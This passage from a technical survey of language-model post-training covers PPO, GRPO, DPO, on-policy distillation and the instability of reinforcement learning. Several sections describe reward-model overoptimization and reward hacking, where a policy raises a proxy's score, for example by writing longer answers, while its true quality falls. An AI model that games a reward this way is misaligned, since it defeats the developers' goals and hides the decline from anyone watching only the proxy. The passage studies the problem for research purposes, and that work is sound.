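The policy also changes its own training data. If one update makes its answers more repetitive, the next batch contains more repetition, and the reward model has to score text unlike the answers people compared. Bai and colleagues had a version of this problem when they trained Anthropic's smaller models. Almost all their comparisons covered answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and the smaller models wrote quite differently. The smaller models were generally harder to stabilise, and the team stopped some runs early.

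### Dropping the value model

When ChatGPT made RLHF famous, many developers started from PPO because OpenAI had used it. According to Lambert, later projects, including *Back to Basics* (2024), returned to REINFORCE, a simpler method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the answer's reward, usually after subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, as long as the current policy generated the answer.

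A value model is one way to get a baseline. Another is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them. In REINFORCE leave-one-out, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the whole group's average and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

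Suppose a checker accepts one of eight answers, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is cruder than PPO's estimate but avoids training a second network.

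Without the value model, three models remain. A checker can replace the reward model, and dropping the KL penalty removes the need for the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant for mathematical reasoning, makes both changes. It omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Meta chose simpler methods over these algorithms when it post-trained Llama 3.

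### When every rollout fails

GRPO can learn only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all rollouts in a group of eight fail is $0.99^8$, or 92%. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. The same happens with problems the model almost always solves, because usually every rollout succeeds.

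| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | about 0 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

Larger groups help, but they require more computation. In an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled more groups than they needed and discarded those whose answers were all right or all wrong. This keeps each batch informative, although the discarded rollouts still use computation and the hardest problems contribute least. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook on small-scale training with checked answers, Verma (2026) recommends getting SFT right first and adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Partial credit can give failed answers different rewards, but it also creates new ways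 to earn reward without solving the problem.

This difficulty mainly affects RLVR. A reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, so a group of answers it scores nearly always provides some signal. That signal may be poor, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even trivial score differences into large advantages.

### The mathematics of overoptimization

Stiennon's labellers found that summaries improved and then got worse as training against a reward model continued. Measuring this effect precisely would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred,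 and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. For PPO, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $R$ is the gain over that model. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

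| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 36 | 54.6 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.32 |

Most of the gain comes early, and the curve is fairly flat around its peak. By a KL divergence of 54.6, the policy is no better than before training. The formula cannot hold very close to a KL divergence of zero, where its slope would be infinite.

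For rejection sampling, which samples $n$ answers and returns the one the proxy scores highest, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. PPO needed much more KL divergence than rejection sampling for the same gain, so KL divergence is useful for tracking a single method but not for comparing the two.

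Some of the shortfall is selection bias. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus random noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to be good but also to have scores inflated by the noise. With well-behaved noise, however, the true reward still rises whenever the proxy's score does, so a fall in the true reward must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true for the lengths in its training data but false beyond them.

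Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. More data generally helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the policy larger hardly changed where the peak occurred. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, which agrees with the caution in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that this result may depend on their settings.

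They also estimated how much it would help to retrain the reward model during a run, as Anthropic did. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, dividing a run into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward. In the example above, splitting the run into two rounds would raise the reward at a KL divergence of 7.4 from 1.36 to 2.30. Both assumptions are optimistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

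Bai and colleagues had already noticed a simpler relation in Anthropic's runs, where reward rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy raises reward in proportion to the change, but raises KL divergence in proportion to its square. Their reward was the preference model's own score, so the result does not contradict Gao's curve. Gao's team also saw the proxy's score grow roughly linearly at large distances while the gold reward was falling, so developers who watch only the reward model's score during training would not see that the gold reward had peaked.

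A single run can also train too far for one goal while not training far enough for another. In one of Anthropic's runs, harmlessness scores reached the extreme upper end of the range in the human comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still well within that range.

### Does later work confirm the curve?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the formula on DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

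The early rise now has a theoretical explanation too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy trained on $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$, can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

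where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can therefore rise with $\sqrt{K}$ until the comparisons run out of information, after which moving further only risks overoptimization. The ceiling rises slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. But $\log M$ fit almost as well, with 0.990, and only the larger proxies gave statistically significant support for the square root. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model without any reinforcement learning, so they tested the limit on what can be learned from a reward model, not how PPO behaves.

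One later result fits Gao's findings less well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied output. Its 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL divergences that did not cause immediate collapse in models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A KL divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

Output quality is well established to rise and then fall as a model is trained against a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in human ratings. The exact formula for the pattern is based almost entirely on experiments that used models as judges. The formula also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues describe as the main limitation of their work.

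### Two programs, one token

By 2026, much of the work on stabilising reinforcement learning addressed a problem unrelated to human judgement. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls reinforcement learning at the largest scale "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". A run for Reflection's model Beam used about 10,500 processors for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Sampling at this scale needs software built for speed, and separate training software then recalculates the probability of every sampled token to compute the update.

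The sampler and the training software run the same model and should give each token the same probability, but they rarely do. They may use different numerical precision or contain different bugs. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in 4-bit arithmetic, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 makes 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) makes 2. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the two programs may also choose different parts for the same token. Some rollouts take hours, and the training software updates the model before they finish, so the sampler's copy is also out of date.

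*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) described runs that train normally and then suddenly collapse. The mismatch can also grow during training. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) traces this growth in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

SFT tolerates a far larger mismatch, since people or entirely different models often write its training answers. Marek and Ryabinin explain the contrast with a case where every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The model must choose between tokens A and B. The training software gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Each sampled A raises the model's raw score for A by 0.5 units, and each sampled B lowers it by 0.5. The average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so A becomes more likely even though it earns no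 more reward than B. They call this average change "drift".

Drift pulls the trained model towards the sampler. In SFT, this is harmless because the source of the answers stays fixed, and the model settles at the best imitation of it. In reinforcement learning, the developers copy the updated weights to the sampler, whose bias again makes A more probable than it is under the trained model, so the error accumulates. GRPO's baseline reduces drift but does not remove it, because a half-written answer that is going well still has a positive expected advantage, even though the average advantage over the whole group is zero.

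### Corrections for the mismatch

Importance sampling, the standard remedy, weights each sampled answer by its probability under the training software divided by its probability under the sampler. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.83 and B 1.25, and the average push becomes zero. For a whole answer, the weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the training software, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and that one answer outweighs the rest of the batch.

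Truncated importance sampling weights each token separately and caps the weight, for instance at 2. Masked importance sampling discards tokens whose ratios are too extreme. Both methods keep updates to a reasonable size but leave some of the drift uncorrected.

Score centering removes the average push directly. In the example, it subtracts 0.1 from every update, so A pushes up by 0.4 and B pushes down by 0.6. The average is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The calculation needs the sampler's probabilities for all possible tokens, but Marek and Ryabinin found that storing only the 128 most likely ones worked just as well and added less than 1% to the running time.

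These methods were tested on mathematics problems with checked answers, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and samplers of decreasing numerical precision. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy. When the sampler's intermediate results were stored in 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method finished below 5%.

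In a further test with a small model, they updated the sampler only once every 64 steps. Score centering then worked best when combined with truncated or masked importance sampling. They suggest that score centering alone still weights tokens by how often the out-of-date sampler chose them, and that truncated importance sampling partly corrects this. PPO's clipping worked with the out-of-date sampler but not with low precision. All these settings were deliberately severe and the answers were short, so the results are indirect evidence about long runs with a slight mismatch.

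*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that score centering can still fail when the trained model moves far from the sampler. The paper adds a KL penalty to keep the two close. This penalty compares the model with the current sampler, whereas the usual RLHF penalty compares it with the original SFT model. Together with truncated importance sampling, the added penalty gave the best results on all six of the paper's agent tasks, which included online shopping, games and software engineering.

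Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that importance sampling may fail in long runs and that the mismatch is partly an optimisation problem. In their companion experiment with Qwen3-4B, smaller updates alone kept the mismatch under control for nearly 3,000 steps.

Score centering has nonetheless spread quickly. Lambert listed Tinker's StableReinforce method and the model Ripple-65B among its adopters three months after its publication. Nearly all the evidence for these corrections comes from tasks with automatic rewards. The mismatch arises in the same way under RLHF, but a learned reward also brings overoptimization, which none of these methods prevents.

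### How SFT fails

SFT is stable more because its data are fixed than because of its loss. Marek and Ryabinin point out that reinforcement learning with only positive rewards and a slightly wrong sampler is also a kind of imitation, because the model copies the successful answers of a biased version of itself. This was the least stable of the online set-ups they compared. Training on fixed data can also be unstable. If developers reverse the loss to push the model away from bad answers, the loss has no lower limit, because a log-probability can fall forever, and the model may collapse.

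A training run can go smoothly and still produce a worse model. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a form of overoptimization in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the real goal is performance on new ones. Gekhman's model, which became less accurate as it memorised unfamiliar facts, is one example. A rise in held-out loss is an imperfect warning, because labellers' ratings of InstructGPT's SFT model kept improving after that loss had begun to rise.

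The loss also doesn't measure whether the targets were right. Verma's handbook includes a chapter on a masking bug that "silently kills SFT". If the wrong tokens count towards the loss, it can fall normally while the model learns to write text it should only read.

Earlier skills can also disappear unnoticed, because the loss measures only how well the model fits the demonstrations. For example, GPT-3 scored lower on the reading test DROP after SFT, and researchers have since measured this kind of forgetting in more detail.

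## What do the methods between the two achieve?

Several methods fall between imitating demonstrations and running PPO. They learn from preferences or rewards but use a loss close to that of SFT, so they avoid some of the components that make reinforcement learning unstable. Each leaves out a different part of RLHF, so comparing them gives some idea of which parts matter.

### Picking the best of many answers

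The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample several answers from the language model and return the one with the highest score, which needs no further training. With 64 answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one is in the top 5% of what the language model would write, as ranked by the reward model.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared this form of rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. Its versions of GPT-3 answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web through a text-only browser and quoting pages as references. The team first trained the models with SFT on about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. In tests of the 175-billion-parameter model, labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the SFT model 68% of the time,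 while they preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with rejection sampling brought little benefit over rejection sampling alone, so the team left PPO out of its main evaluations. Labellers preferred the final system's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time.

Rejection sampling had the advantage of using about 64 times as much computation on each question, and PPO did help somewhat when little computation was available for answering. Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons too. With many attempts, the model could visit more websites, and the reward model could score the results with hindsight. PPO also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. And the reward model had trained mostly on answers from SFT and rejection sampling, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. The team also closed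 much of the gap it had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning by tuning the SFT baseline's sampling temperature and number of passes through the data.

### Fine-tuning on the selected answers

Writing 64 answers to every question takes a lot of computation for a public assistant. Developers can instead run SFT on the selected answers, so that the model learns to write such answers on the first attempt. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly this way.

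This procedure can come very close to reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, if the reward is 1 for selected answers and 0 for the rest, only the selected answers contribute to the update, and each contributes the same as it would in SFT. So a developer who samples from the current model, makes one update on the selected answers and then samples again is doing the same thing as REINFORCE without a baseline, except for the size of the steps.

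The match weakens if developers make many updates on the same answers, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues cite work that interprets SFT on selected answers as maximising a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. One way to see this uses the fact that $z \geq 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$. If the reward is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, r\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right) r\right]$$

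Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers. Up to a constant, the right-hand side is the SFT objective with each answer weighted by its reward. The two sides are equal before training starts. When the probability of a good answer has doubled, that answer counts 2 on the left and 1.69 on the right. When its probability is ten times the original, it counts 10 on the left and 3.3 on the right. SFT on a fixed set of selected answers therefore follows the reinforcement learning objective closely at first, then less closely as training continues, until the developers sample new answers.

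*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested how many times a model can usefully be updated on the same batch of answers. In an artificial task that rewarded short answers, fine-tuning on selected answers worked better with two updates per batch than with one, but many more updates made the results worse. PPO, which stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, did about as well with eight updates as with one.

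Even with fresh answers, rejection sampling learns nothing from the failures, which GRPO would make less likely.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

DPO keeps the losing answers and drops the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

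The term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. What remains of each reward is $\beta h(y)$, where the log-ratio $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Putting this into the ordinary reward model loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

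where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The language model now plays both parts. Its own probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, serve as the reward, and fitting that reward to people's choices trains the policy directly.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.5 and lowered that of the other by 0.5. The preferred answer is then 1.65 times as likely as under the reference model, and the other 0.61 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. The implied probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5%, and the loss is 0.644, down from 0.693 before training, when both log-ratios were zero.

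The gradient raises $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ with the same weight, which is $\beta$ times the implied probability of the wrong choice. In the example, the weight is 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.0475. When the margin reaches 3, the weight is less than a tenth of its starting value, so training concentrates on pairs the model still orders wrongly or only narrowly gets right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

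DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, with no reward model, value model or rollouts. It also seemed to work better than PPO in the original experiments. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. But the PPO baselines may have been weak. For dialogue, the researchers could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia 2.8B, a small base model.

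### What training on fixed pairs leaves out

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If they were −2 and −3 instead of +0.5 and −0.5, the loss would still be 0.644, even though the preferred answer would now have less than a seventh of its original probability. The probability lost by both answers would have to go to other answers that nobody compared.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) constructed an extreme case in which the reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third. The only comparison in the data prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy can minimize it while giving the third answer 90% of the time. RLHF cannot arrive at this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for any policy that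 gives an answer the reference model never gives.

The problem also appears in milder forms. In a small simulation by the same team, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was in none of the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such answers, but PPO samples them during training, so the KL penalty can act on them. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO made both preferred and rejected answers less likely. With a 7-billion-parameter model and answer pairs that often came from models of very different ability, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that DPO works more as intended when the two answers are easy to tell apart and the model is large enough.

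A fixed dataset also goes out of date. As the policy changes, it makes errors that don't appear in any of the pairs, and DPO cannot detect them.

### DPO against PPO

Two 2024 studies compared DPO and PPO on the same preference data. In one, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. GPT-4 judged the PPO model's answers better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. On a separate safety dataset, the DPO model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and the PPO model 99.5%. Much of this difference came from a mismatch between the starting model and the answers in the dataset. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers, with a reward model choosing between them, raised it to 99.9%, although the resulting model was less helpful than the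 PPO model.

The gap was largest in competitive programming, where the team checked answers with tests instead of human preferences. They started from a 34-billion-parameter code model, drew 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. Repeated DPO solved 3.2%, and DPO on fixed pairs solved none because the model had started producing meaningless fragments of code.

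PPO's success depended on careful tuning. On the introductory problems of a second programming benchmark, untuned PPO scored 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. Larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT. A team without time for this tuning might reasonably have concluded that DPO or SFT was better.

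In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference on general abilities. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on five preference datasets with each method and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. With the best dataset, which used AI-generated preferences, the average score rose from 56.8 after SFT to 61.0 with DPO and 62.2 with PPO, so DPO achieved more than three quarters of PPO's improvement.

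The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the lowest was well below the SFT model's. A better reward model helped PPO less than expected. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score on school mathematics from 53 to 58, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

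These studies compare whole methods, which differ in several respects. Tajwar and colleagues instead classified methods by whether they sample from the current model and whether they push bad answers down:

| Method | Fresh answers from the current model | Lowers bad answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | No | No |
| Repeated rejection sampling and SFT | Yes | No |
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | Yes |
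| PPO and REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on fresh pairs | Yes | Yes |

In the experiments, fresh answers and negative feedback each helped separately, and combining them helped most. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO on fresh pairs learned faster than PPO and reached a better result than either PPO or DPO on fixed pairs. When the reward favoured answers of typical length, all the methods did about equally well. Adding fresh answers or negative feedback is therefore most useful when training has to change a model's behaviour a lot.

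### Fresh pairs close most of the gap

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a cleaner test at Meta. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied only how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers with the latest weights. This ranged from never, so that the starting model wrote all the answers, to every step. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to ordinary user requests.

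| Training | Math500, trained with a checker (% correct) | AlpacaEval, trained with a reward model (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The same checker or reward model judged the answers throughout, so the difference between the DPO rows comes from how fresh the answers were. DPO with fresh answers matched GRPO in mathematics. GRPO scored lower on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, but higher on a second test of user requests when GPT-4o was the judge, so neither algorithm clearly won. On Math500, updating the copy of the model that writes the answers only once every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, which makes sampling much easier to organise.

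These results seem to conflict with the failure of repeated DPO in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. The way the pairs were built may explain the difference. Xu's team sampled only five programs per problem between rounds and, when all five failed, used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Many pairs therefore contrasted a correct program from the dataset with a failed one from the model. Lanchantin's team instead skipped mathematics problems for which the model had not produced both a right and a wrong answer.

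Outside language models, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar pattern for a model that predicts protein structures. With 100 scored samples, DPO did about equally well on fresh and fixed pairs. With 1,000, training on fresh pairs reached an accuracy of 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on fixed pairs stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many samples were scored. The test covered only one protein. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that flaws in DPO's loss may account for part of its disadvantage. If so, a better loss could make training on fixed pairs competitive in some settings.

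### A teacher for every token

Fresh answers solve one of the problems with SFT, but a reward model or a checker still gives only one score for each answer. On-policy distillation gets around this limit by using a stronger model as a teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then reads it and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

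If the student chose a token with a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the reward is −3.0, and training makes the token much less likely. If the student's probability was 0.5 and the teacher's is 0.7, the reward is +0.34. The negative of this reward, averaged over the student's answers, is the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This is the KL penalty from RLHF with the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines implemented it by changing only about one line of a reinforcement learning program.

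In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher assigned low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. A checker would have penalised every token in the answer equally. The teacher also needs only one pass over the text and can grade an unfinished answer, so the rollouts can be short.

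Thinking Machines first used SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with another model's answers, and it reached 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extending the SFT trend suggests that continuing with SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation, depending on whether writing the SFT answers is counted. However, nobody ran that longer SFT, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

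The developers of Qwen3 had reported a similar comparison, with both methods starting from a model trained by SFT on other models' answers:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.0 | Not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

None of these savings accounts for the computation used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used it to teach a fresh copy of its own base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. They conclude that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that once a model has found one, distillation can teach it to another model with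 far less.

The same method can restore lost behaviour. After fine-tuning on a mixture of company documents and chat data, a Qwen3 model answered 36% of questions about the company correctly, up from 18%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised that score to 83% without reducing the model's knowledge of the company.

SFT on a model's own answers did not preserve behaviour in this way. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on unselected samples of its own output, the model became worse at following instructions. They attribute this to slight differences between each batch and the model's true distribution. The first updates change the model, so the remaining samples no longer match what it would write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed, so these errors do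 not build up.

A higher-scoring teacher is not always enough for on-policy distillation to succeed. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the student and teacher must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training.

### When a model teaches itself

Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given information the student lacks, such as a worked solution to the problem. The student writes an answer, and the copy grades the tokens in that answer.

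The extra information makes the copy better at the task. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the beginnings of its own failed answers. The model reached the correct answer in 77% of cases when it was also given the reference solution, and in 37% without it. An unrelated solution gave no benefit.

The teacher is given the reference solution, but the student is not. Suppose that half of the reference solutions to a type of problem begin with algebra and half with a diagram. The teacher assigns a high probability to whichever opening its solution uses. Without the solution, the student minimises the loss that the paper analyses by learning the average, a 50% chance of each. Training can therefore make the student less certain about how to begin without making it better at choosing.

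Several other papers question how useful the teacher's grades are. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) argues that finding the mistake in a solution often takes reasoning, which a teacher that only assigns probabilities does not do. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) describes "teacher drift", in which the teacher increasingly accepts the student's faulty reasoning as errors accumulate in the text it is reading. The paper proposes training only on the parts of an answer from which the teacher can still recover.

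Even when scores improve, the teacher's access to solutions may not be the reason. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics. The largest gains came when the teacher was in "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before an answer, and the student was not. Teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as or better than those that also saw the solution. The student was mostly picking up habits from the model's existing thinking mode. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave the teacher a full solution, only the answer, or unrelated material. One of the models tested, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every condition.

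Self-distillation has worked better for changing how a model writes than for teaching it to solve harder problems. A student model can learn to be brief, for example, without seeing any hidden solution. LMSYS (2026) used self-distillation to shorten the reasoning of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model without rewarding correct answers, and performance held up.

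## Does reinforcement learning generalise better and forget less?

An assistant needs to handle requests that its developers never anticipated and keep its old skills after each new round of training. Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning helps with both more than SFT does. The evidence is more consistent for forgetting than for generalisation, but nearly all the evidence on forgetting comes from training on automatically checked answers, and the main study of reward-model RLHF found mixed results.

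### RLHF on unfamiliar requests

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran the comparison closest to the training of a real assistant. They used versions of LLaMA 7B and a reward model trained on human comparisons. For summarisation, they trained on Stiennon's Reddit data and tested on news articles as well as Reddit posts. For instruction following, they took finished models from a project called AlpacaFarm, whose SFT model had imitated text-davinci-003. They tested these models on three sets of requests:

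- new instructions generated in the same way as the training data
- AlpacaEval, a collection of requests from other public datasets
- "sequential instructions", which put several dependent steps into one request.

GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer, and RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test set, familiar or unfamiliar. This could reflect better performance in general rather than better generalisation, so Kirk's team also measured how far each model's win rate fell between familiar and unfamiliar tests. On news articles and AlpacaEval, the fall was about the same for both methods. RLHF's win rate fell much less than SFT's only on the sequential instructions, the hardest set. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's advantage was about 3.5 percentage points larger on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions.

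The team also tried rejection sampling, using the reward model to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model. This did better than RLHF at summarising but worse at following instructions. The reward model generalised well to news, where it predicted 71.6% of labellers' choices, compared with 75.8% on Reddit. At least for summaries, much of RLHF's advantage over SFT may therefore come from having a good reward model, whatever method uses it.

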